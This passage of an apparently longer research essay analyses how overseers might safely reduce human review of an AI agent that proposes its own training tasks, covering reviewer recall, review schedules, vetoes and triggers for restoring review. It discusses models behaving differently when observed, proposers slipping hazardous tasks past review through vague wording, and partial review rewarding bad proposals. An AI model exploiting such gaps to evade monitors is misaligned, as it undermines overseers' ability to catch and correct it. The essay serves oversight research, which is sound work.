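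They recommend a more modest claim about the next stretch of operation instead of the system's whole lifetime. If an assessor is 92% sure that a system has no dangerous faults, a clean period supports 95% confidence in a further accident-free period about five times as long. A single accident would defeat this argument by proving that a fault exists. The approach suits an overseer deciding whether to relax review for a limited time, but 92% confidence in a faultless proposer would be very hard to justify.

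### Bad tasks that the reviewer overlooked

When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For a curriculum, the equivalent question is what share of bad tasks the reviewer catches (recall). If recall is r and a share p of tasks is bad, the chance of finding no bad tasks in n is (1 − rp)ⁿ, and the upper limit on p becomes 3/(rn). With 80% recall, the limit after 300 tasks is 1.25%.

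| Reviewer's recall | Limit after 300 tasks with none found bad | Tasks needed to show a rate below 3.7% | Tasks needed to show a rate below 0.0375% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 80 | 8,000 |
| 80% | 1.25% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 55% | 1.8% | 150 | 14,500 |
| 20% | 5% | 400 | 40,000 |
| 5% | 20% | 1,600 | 160,000 |

AutoRT's filter had a recall of 55%. A reviewer might have a recall of only 5% for tasks that look harmless but make the agent less cautious, and 300 approvals would then be almost no evidence of how common such tasks are. The table keeps the tolerable rates fixed, but a weaker reviewer is also less useful, so an overseer could reasonably stop the review at a somewhat higher rate.

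Vets face the same problem when they try to show that cattle are free from a disease. They choose a "design prevalence", the level of infection that the survey should be able to detect, and allow for infected animals that test negative (reviewed by Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024). For lumpy skin disease, a viral infection, *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* (Calistri, De Clercq and colleagues, 2020) suggests a design prevalence of 3.5%. With a test that detects 80% of cases, the formula gives a sample of about 107 herds.

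The overseer also has to estimate recall, for example from planted tasks. If the reviewer catches 11 of 20, recall could plausibly be as low as a third. Using a third instead of 55% raises the limit after 300 tasks from 1.8% to 3%.

A machine reviewer could read 160,000 tasks, but that doesn't help if it can't recognise the hazard. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues similarly that cheap computing has made very long software tests feasible, so confidence in the software now depends more on whether the test set-up and the means of judging its results can be trusted.

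The reviewer should also record why each task was bad. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record a failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. Such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. AutoRT's evaluation lost a similar detail by counting unsafe and impossible tasks together.

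### A curriculum that keeps moving

The forecasts for self-driving cars hold only if neither the car nor the way it is used changes. For instance, Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict safety in winter.

An automatic curriculum is designed to change both the agent and its tasks. Once the household robot can reliably stack plates, proposing that task earns no learnability reward, so the reward favors moving on to wine glasses and perhaps to knives. The 300 clean tasks would then come from an earlier stage of training. Each update also changes the solver, and often the proposer, so the record is partly about an earlier agent.

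Littlewood and Strigini point out that a software repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and the only way they see to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time. An overseer who applied that standard to training would restart the count of clean tasks after every update. With 512 tasks per step, even a perfect reviewer who read them all could never get the upper limit on the rate of bad tasks below about 0.6%.

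Restarting the record with each new version of an agent is probably too strict, because consecutive versions have a lot in common. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much of an old record remains useful. In their example, a self-driving car has a clean record from winter, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

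The old record would probably be weaker evidence in a curriculum than in the car example, where the car stays the same and its new conditions are probably easier. A proposer keeps looking for harder tasks, so an overseer would struggle to justify 90% confidence that the new tasks are no more dangerous than the old ones.

A record can also fail to carry over when the agent does the same task in a different way. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models with ordinary instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard. The models chose the hazardous action in 14% of cases when answering in chat, but carried it out in 47% when controlling a simulated robot arm. For one model, the rate rose from 2% in chat to 80% with the arm.

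In one task, someone asks the robot to move a knife off a chopping board when the only free space is a child's toy box. The models chose the toy box in 4 of 240 cases when they gave a single answer or wrote a complete plan, but in 69 of 120 when they acted step by step. A reviewer who had read only the answers and plans would have seen an almost clean record. But the increase across all tasks came from the three open-weight models, and the three closed ones showed no measurable change. A clean record in one setting sometimes holds in another, but an overseer has to test the agent there to know.

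### Behaviour without a reviewer

Models can behave differently when they believe someone is testing or observing them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. A record collected under review may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent behaves without review.

Reducing review can also change an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't notice the reduction, because review was part of its training. If the reward for a bad task that gets through equals the penalty for one that is vetoed, vetoes deter the agent from proposing bad tasks only when the reviewer catches more than half of them. A reviewer who catches 80% of the bad tasks they read, but starts reading only half of all tasks, will catch 40% of the bad ones, so training will begin to encourage them. Reviewers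 could not have predicted this change from the agent's clean record under full review.

If reviewers pick tasks at random after the proposer has submitted them, the proposer can't tailor its proposals to which ones will be reviewed, so the reviewed tasks are a fair sample of all those submitted. But a record from 10% review is evidence only about how the agent behaves at that rate, and can't show what it would do if the review stopped.

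### How much risk is left

A low rate of bad tasks can still mean many bad tasks. In a training run of 51,200 tasks, a rate of 0.0375% would mean about 19 bad ones. Whether 19 is tolerable depends on how much harm each could do.

When nobody can show that software is reliable enough, designers can make the rest of the system less dependent on it. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidance for nuclear power stations that never let assessors assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms.

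Overseers of a curriculum can similarly limit the damage from bad tasks, which will often be easier than proving that they are rare. In the earlier example of lasting harm, testing the agent after each update and restoring the old version when necessary raised the tolerable rate of bad tasks from about 0.37% to 3.4%, which cuts the number of clean tasks needed from roughly 800 to 90.

### Evidence beyond the record

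Supporters of reducing review can fairly reply that an overseer has more evidence than a count of bad tasks, but Littlewood and Strigini caution that combining several kinds of evidence usually increases confidence only modestly.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than real failures. Suppose the household robot has 20 near misses, such as carrying a knife too close to someone, for each bad task. If 300 tasks include no near misses, the upper limit on the near-miss rate is 1%, so the upper limit on the rate of bad tasks is about 0.05%. This depends on the 20-to-1 ratio, which may change as the agent learns. Bishop and colleagues say that a major concern for self-driving cars is working out how such early signs relate to actual accidents.

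The overseer can also keep some risky tasks out of training and use them only for testing. A random sample of 300 proposals might include only three with a knife, whereas a simulated test can include 100. If the agent handles all 100 safely, it probably mishandles no more than 3% of knife tasks. If knives come up in 1% of the curriculum, mishandled knife tasks make up at most 0.03% of the total. The overseer would need 10,000 clean tasks from random review to show the same limit.

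Repeating the test after each update keeps the evidence current, but the test covers only the hazards that someone thought to include. *SayDo* suggests that the agent should control the arm during the test, not just describe what it would do. Planted tasks add a measure of the reviewer's recall, but they don't show how common real bad tasks are.

An agent's written reasoning can help separate good judgement from luck. Alt found that in 55% of the unsafe episodes where models acted step by step, the models had flagged the hazard before going ahead. If a robot noticed that a toy box was a bad place for a knife and was about to put the knife there anyway, but dropped it first, a record of outcomes would show only a clumsy failure. Reviewers would need to read the reasoning to find the much more serious problem, which is that the robot was going ahead despite having recognised the hazard.

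Evidence about a model's internal workings could help most in predicting how it would behave unobserved. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from remarking that it was being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to take misaligned actions. A result like this would be a good reason to keep reviewing an agent, however clean its record. Finding no change would be weaker evidence, because the steered model might still be aware of the test without mentioning it.

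## Ways of reducing human review over time

An overseer who decides that an agent needs less review still has to choose which tasks to stop reviewing and what would make them start again. They could lower the review rate on fixed dates or once the agent has a clean record. They could stop reviewing some kinds of task but not others, or review only the tasks the agent asks about. They could also review a random sample for as long as training lasts.

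### Five schedules on the same thousand tasks

Suppose a household robot proposes 1,000 practice tasks, ten of them bad. Three of the bad tasks come early, the last of these at task 150. After task 600, an update causes the robot to propose the other seven, at tasks 620, 660, 700, 750, 810, 870 and 940. All seven would have the robot handle knives unsafely, but only those at 700 and 870 mention a knife. The other five have vague wording such as "tidy the cutlery". The reviewer recognises every bad task they read. They read all of the first 200 tasks under every review schedule, so the three early bad ones never reach training.

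With a fixed decline, the reviewer then reads half of the next 200 tasks, a quarter of the 200 after that, then a tenth, then none. With a threshold on the record, they read everything until 300 tasks in a row have been acceptable, which happens at task 450, and then stop. With release by risk class, they keep reading the one task in ten that mentions a sharp object, heat or a person. With review on request, they read only the tasks that the robot marks as uncertain, 40 of the remaining 800, including the one at 870. With a permanent sample, they read a random tenth.

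| Schedule | Tasks read | Bad tasks let through | First bad task caught after 600 | Let through if that catch restores full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed decline | 370 | 6.6 | 34% chance, by task 750 | 5.1 |
| Threshold on the record | 450 | 7 | Never | 7 |
| Release by risk class | 280 | 5 | Task 700 | 2 |
| Review on request | 240 | 6 | Task 870 | 5 |
| Permanent 10% sample | 280 | 6.3 | 52% chance, by task 940 | 4.7 |

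The fractions are averages over many random draws, and the second column leaves out the extra reading after a catch.

The threshold schedule requires the most reading and catches none of the seven, because nothing is added to the record once review stops. The 300 clean tasks were good evidence about the proposer as it was before the update. The fixed decline would have followed the same timetable even if every task had been bad, and it does slightly better only because reviewers happened to still be reading a tenth of the tasks when the habit appeared.

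Release by risk class does best here because two of the seven bad tasks mention a knife. If all seven had been vague, it would have let them all through. Review on request would also have missed all seven if the new habit had made the robot confident. The permanent sample is the only one of the five schedules whose chance of catching a bad task doesn't depend on the task's wording or timing. A sensible combination is to keep reading every task in the risky class and sample a tenth of the rest. That takes 352 readings and lets through 1.7 bad tasks on average if the first catch restores full review. If all seven tasks were vague, it would do as well as the sample alone.

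Reviewing only a sample of tasks catches bad ones slowly, though. At a 10% review rate, an average of nine bad tasks get through before the reviewer catches one, however rare bad tasks are. At 25%, the average is three. If the reviewer reads 10% and recognises only 80% of the bad tasks, the average is 11.5. The first catch takes longer when bad tasks are rarer. At a rate of seven bad tasks in 400 (1.75%), the agent would choose about 570 tasks on average before a reviewer who reads 10% and recognises every bad task found one.

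A small sample is also a poor deterrent. If the reviewer catches only 8% of the bad tasks, the penalty for a veto has to be more than 11.5 times the reward for an uncaught bad task before proposing bad tasks has a negative expected reward.

### Agents that outgrow their safeguards

Researchers have tested some of these schedules on simple agents, though not on agents that choose their own training tasks. In *Parenting*, Frye and Feige (2019) trained an agent that asked for less guidance as its surroundings became familiar. It moved around small grid worlds, including one where it could fall into water and die. Before each step, it asked for guidance with probability pᶠ, where f was the number of times it had already asked in the same immediate surroundings and p was a number the researchers set. In new surroundings f was 0, so the agent always asked. When it asked, it offered two possible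 moves, and the "parent" could choose one, accept either or reject both.

With p at 0.5, the chance that the agent asks again on a visit is 50% after one question and about 0.1% after ten. With p at 0.99, that chance falls to 50% only after 69 questions. An agent that learned by ordinary trial and error died about 2,300 times before it found the best route. The agent with p at 0.5 died 15 times and asked for guidance 25 times. Raising p to 0.99 cut deaths to an average of 0.6 and nearly doubled the number of questions, to 49.

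These questions were safety checks, since the parent could forbid a dangerous move. However, the agent asked less because it had asked before, whether or not the parent had approved its suggestions. Because it learned from the answers, having asked before and having its suggestions approved went together in this simple world. The parent was also a program that never made a mistake.

Frye and Feige also tested how an agent behaved after its supervisor was removed. The agent had learned to reach a goal while the supervisor penalised a forbidden shortcut. In 100 trials without the supervisor, it never took the shortcut, although it got stuck against a wall in four. They explain that the agent received no feedback on unsupervised behaviour, so it had no chance to learn that it could benefit from the supervisor's absence. This is a good reason not to let an agent train on rewards that reviewers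 control only some of the time. The result is weaker evidence about language models, which may have learned about supervision from their training text.

In the method's maturation phase, the parent first judged single moves, then sequences of two, three and four. This let the agent discover strategies that the parent would not have thought of. In a plant-watering task, the parent's own method watered about two plants per episode, while the mature agent came close to the best possible score of more than five. Maturation makes review coarser, much like approving a whole plan instead of each action. It is unknown whether people could keep up in a more complex setting. Faculty's *Parenting autonomous agents for AI Safety* (2019), from the company where the two researchers worked, lists this as something still to test.

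Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, replaced the human supervisor with an automatic instructor. The instructor has a set of safeguards, each of which moves the agent to a safe state when it gets into danger. It switches to the next safeguard when the agent's average score is above one threshold and its rate of rescues is below another. The instructor learns these thresholds by training one agent after another and comparing their final performance.

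In one experiment, agents had to land a spacecraft on a pad surrounded by rough ground. A narrow safeguard kept the spacecraft close to the column above the pad, and a wide one let it stray further. The researchers then tested the agents without any safeguards.

| Safeguard during training | Failures during training | Failures in the test | Successful landings in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow throughout | 1.0 | 30.0% | 72.4% |
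| Wide throughout | 3.4 | 17.6% | 81.4% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 10.5% | 88.4% |
| None | 1,228.8 | 7.9% | 90.1% |

Agents trained under the narrow safeguard were the safest during training but the most dangerous when tested, because they had never met most of the situations in the test. An overseer who vetoes everything risky for months and then stops could produce the same result. Loosening the safeguard in stages avoided most of the danger in testing, though it still led to slightly more test failures than unprotected training.

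This experiment is more relevant than most because the instructor reduced checks on safety. But it found its schedule by experimenting on earlier agents, 30 of them in a second, simpler task, and those agents could fail in simulation without doing damage. An overseer with a single expensive agent can't do that, but might be able to reuse an existing schedule. The spacecraft schedule also worked for agents with noisier sensors, which failed about three times in training and in 10.5% of tests.

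### Robots that call for help less often

Robots often need less human help as they gain experience, and in most of this research that is because they have become more skilful. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system in which an operator watches a robot arm and takes over when it is about to fail. The robot then trains on the corrections. Over three rounds, on tasks such as inserting gears and packing coffee pods, the operator's share of the work fell, but the operator still had to watch the whole time. The equivalent for a curriculum is that vetoes become rarer while the review rate stays at 100%. A fall in interventions therefore doesn't show that anyone has reduced oversight.

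*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot decide when to ask for human help. It asks when several versions of its control program disagree about what to do, or when it estimates a low chance of finishing the task. The supervisor sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the system adjusts its thresholds so that roughly the most unfamiliar 1% and the least promising 1% of situations trigger a request. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the trained robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts alone and in all 20 attempts with help.

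The budget stays the same whether the robot improves or gets worse, because the alarms pick out the worst 1% of situations however bad those are. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could vary, for example by being lower at night, when fewer operators are available. An overseer concerned with safety should then also give the robot less to do at night.

Sirius-Fleet is the closest equivalent to a threshold schedule in robotics. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested it over three rounds in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*. People watched everything in the first round. In later rounds, they checked only when the system predicted a failure or an unfamiliar situation, and its alarms became less sensitive on tasks where people intervened less. With this human help, the robots succeeded more than 95% of the time.

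In this design, no one intervenes when the alarm misses a failure. The system may then treat the lack of intervention as a sign of skill and make the alarm even less sensitive. No such effect appeared in three rounds with five operators, but a slow decline could have gone unnoticed. Random checks would guard against this problem because they would include situations where the alarm did not go off.

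*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared a similar system with Sirius. The share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. Its detector warns an operator when a robot's progress no longer resembles any human demonstration of the task. In one comparison it caught 98% of failures at pouring marbles and 78% at hanging up a mug. It can be slow to detect subtle early mistakes, and it can't assess a task that nobody has demonstrated. An automatic curriculum keeps producing such tasks, and they are the ones where an overseer most needs a warning.

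In all four systems, "failure" and "risk" refer to not completing the task. A robot that swung a knife past a cat before putting the knife in a drawer would count as successful. The results therefore support giving robots less help with completing tasks, but they don't justify fewer safety checks.

### How people's supervision changes with experience

Outside the laboratory, users often decide for themselves when to stop checking an agent's work. In early 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints. Notes on the study by jc-aiwiki give the main figures. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to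 about 9%.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupted more often during complex tasks and when something seemed unusual. This supports the usual interpretation that they replace approval of every step with looser but active monitoring. But the rise in interruptions could partly reflect a switch to automatic approval, even if people were paying less attention than before. People who approve each action can refuse one when the agent asks, so they seldom need to interrupt, whereas under automatic approval interrupting is the main way left to refuse.

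It is also unclear how much of the change is due to trust. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and according to the study, some users may have been adjusting the settings to suit their preferences. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Since August 2026 the default has been an automated check, so it will be even harder to attribute future increases in autonomy to trust.

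The study measured how much users relied on the agent but not how reliable it was for them, so it cannot show whether reliance tracks reliability. One finding suggests that the two are loosely connected at best. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted runs (the top 0.1%) grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. There was no visible dip either, as there might have been if users had gone back to closer checking until they knew the new model. However, these are the most extreme runs, and the typical run stayed at about 45 seconds.

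Anthropic concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that a model could complete tasks that take a person about five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. Such estimates also refer to tasks that a model completes half the time, which is too unreliable to justify ending human review, and even a very capable agent can do things that nobody authorised.

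Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands provides more direct evidence. Testers refused fewer of these commands later in a session, although the commands were no safer. This suggests that people can come to rely on an agent more through habit alone, so an overseer shouldn't treat their own growing comfort as a reason to lower the review rate.

### What policies say about widening autonomy

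A common policy position is that an agent should earn autonomy through demonstrated performance. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) sets out four stages. At first the agent only makes recommendations and a person decides. Next, the agent and the person plan and carry out work together. Then the agent does limited tasks by itself under human review, and finally it works with wider freedom inside limits that people can audit. An agent should move up only after showing that it is reliable and safe, and high-risk actions may still need a person's approval at any stage.

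Cheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that answers customers' emails. After the agent writes a message, a rule pauses it until the person who started the job approves the text. They present this as an illustration, not a test. The framework indicates which direction an overseer should move in, but it gives no figure for how much reliability is enough, so overseers have to choose that threshold themselves, which is the hard part.

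Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which the company uses to train its models, asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight "during the current phase of development" and to generally prioritize this over its other aims. When Anthropic announced the document, it explained that a current model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, and that people need to be able to correct them.

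A model with flawed values might be confident in a bad task, so its confidence is not a safe basis for deciding which tasks a person reviews. The phrase "current phase" also implies that the priority could change later, so it matters who would decide. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi objects that the constitution is meant to be revised but doesn't establish who has to approve the changes. A training project can have the same gap. If the engineers who want a faster run can also lower the review rate, they have a conflict of interest, so someone else should have to approve the reduction.

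People can read fewer of an agent's proposals and still keep the power to stop and correct it, so a developer can ask a model to respect oversight while asking people to approve less. Anthropic did both in 2026, when it published Claude's constitution in January and replaced most of Claude Code's approval requests with an automated check in August.

### Keeping the veto while review falls

The argument for never removing the veto is that it takes little effort to keep and matters most when the overseer's estimate is wrong. An overseer who no longer reads tasks about wiping tables can still pause training, delete a task from the pool or restore an earlier version of the robot. Cheng and colleagues retain monitoring, human intervention and the ability to undo changes at all four stages. An overseer can also lose the veto unintentionally. In the Oversight Game, for example, a person can't stop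 an agent that goes ahead without asking, so a schedule based only on the agent's requests would let the agent decide when the person can use the veto.

An unused veto may not work when someone needs it. The person may have forgotten how the curriculum is organised, or the earlier version they want to restore may no longer run. Overseers can reduce this risk with regular drills in which they pause a run, remove a planted task and restore an old version.

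Permanent review takes people's time for as long as the agent trains. At 30 seconds per task, reading a 10% sample of a run with 51,200 tasks takes about 43 hours. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated check completed about 25% more code changes, although teams that adopt such a feature early may be more productive anyway.

Constant supervision can also be less effective than helping only when asked. Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once. When participants watched continuously and decided for themselves when to step in, the robots completed 5.1 tasks on average. With *ThriftyDAgger*, which has the robots request help, they completed 9.2, even though participants played a memory game between requests. A reviewer who approves everything out of habit may do harm, because others will believe that someone has checked.

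These are strong arguments against reviewing every task forever, but much weaker arguments against permanently reviewing a small sample. The time this takes is easy to limit, and planted tasks can test whether the reviewer is still paying attention. The most defensible arrangement is therefore for humans to keep a permanent veto, gradually reduce the review rate for ordinary tasks to a minimum above zero, and review (or ban) every task that could do irreversible harm.

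### When to bring review back

The overseer should decide in advance what will restore full review, because people are tempted to explain away a bad task when a run is going well. The clearest trigger is an incident, such as a bad task in the sample, a near miss or a worse result on a regular safety test. In the example of 1,000 tasks, a reviewer who caught the bad task at 700 and then read everything would stop the remaining four, but the robot would already have trained on the two at 620 and 660. Someone would have to find those two among the earlier tasks, delete them from the pool and test the robot, then restore an older version if its behaviour had changed.

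Restoring review should be easier than relaxing it. *ThriftyDAgger* applies a similar rule to control of a robot. A person takes over when the estimated risk is among the highest 1%, but the robot gets control back only when the risk is below the median and its intended move is close to the person's. Hoque and colleagues did this partly to avoid constant switching. For a curriculum, one bad task might restore full review, and 300 clean ones might be needed to end it. A mistaken veto could then cause a lot of unnecessary reading, so a second reviewer should check the vetoed task while full review is in force.

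Developers can also restore full review when they replace the underlying model, change the reward or give the agent new tools. Full review would never end if every training update triggered it, so developers can run a fixed set of tests after routine updates instead.

New kinds of task should also start under full review, as they did in the first round of Sirius-Fleet. This depends on recognising that a kind is new. If tasks are sorted by the proposer's wording, "tidy the cutlery" will pass as ordinary tidying, and the robot will pick up a knife before anyone has reviewed a task involving knives. Sorting tasks by the objects and tools in the robot's plan would be harder to evade.

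The rule for new tasks also limits how far review can fall. If bad tasks cause moderate harm, a kind of task can be released from full review after about 80 clean examples. A curriculum that stays with each kind for 1,000 tasks would then need review of about 8% of them, plus the permanent sample, while one that moves on after every 100 would need 80%, however well the agent behaved.
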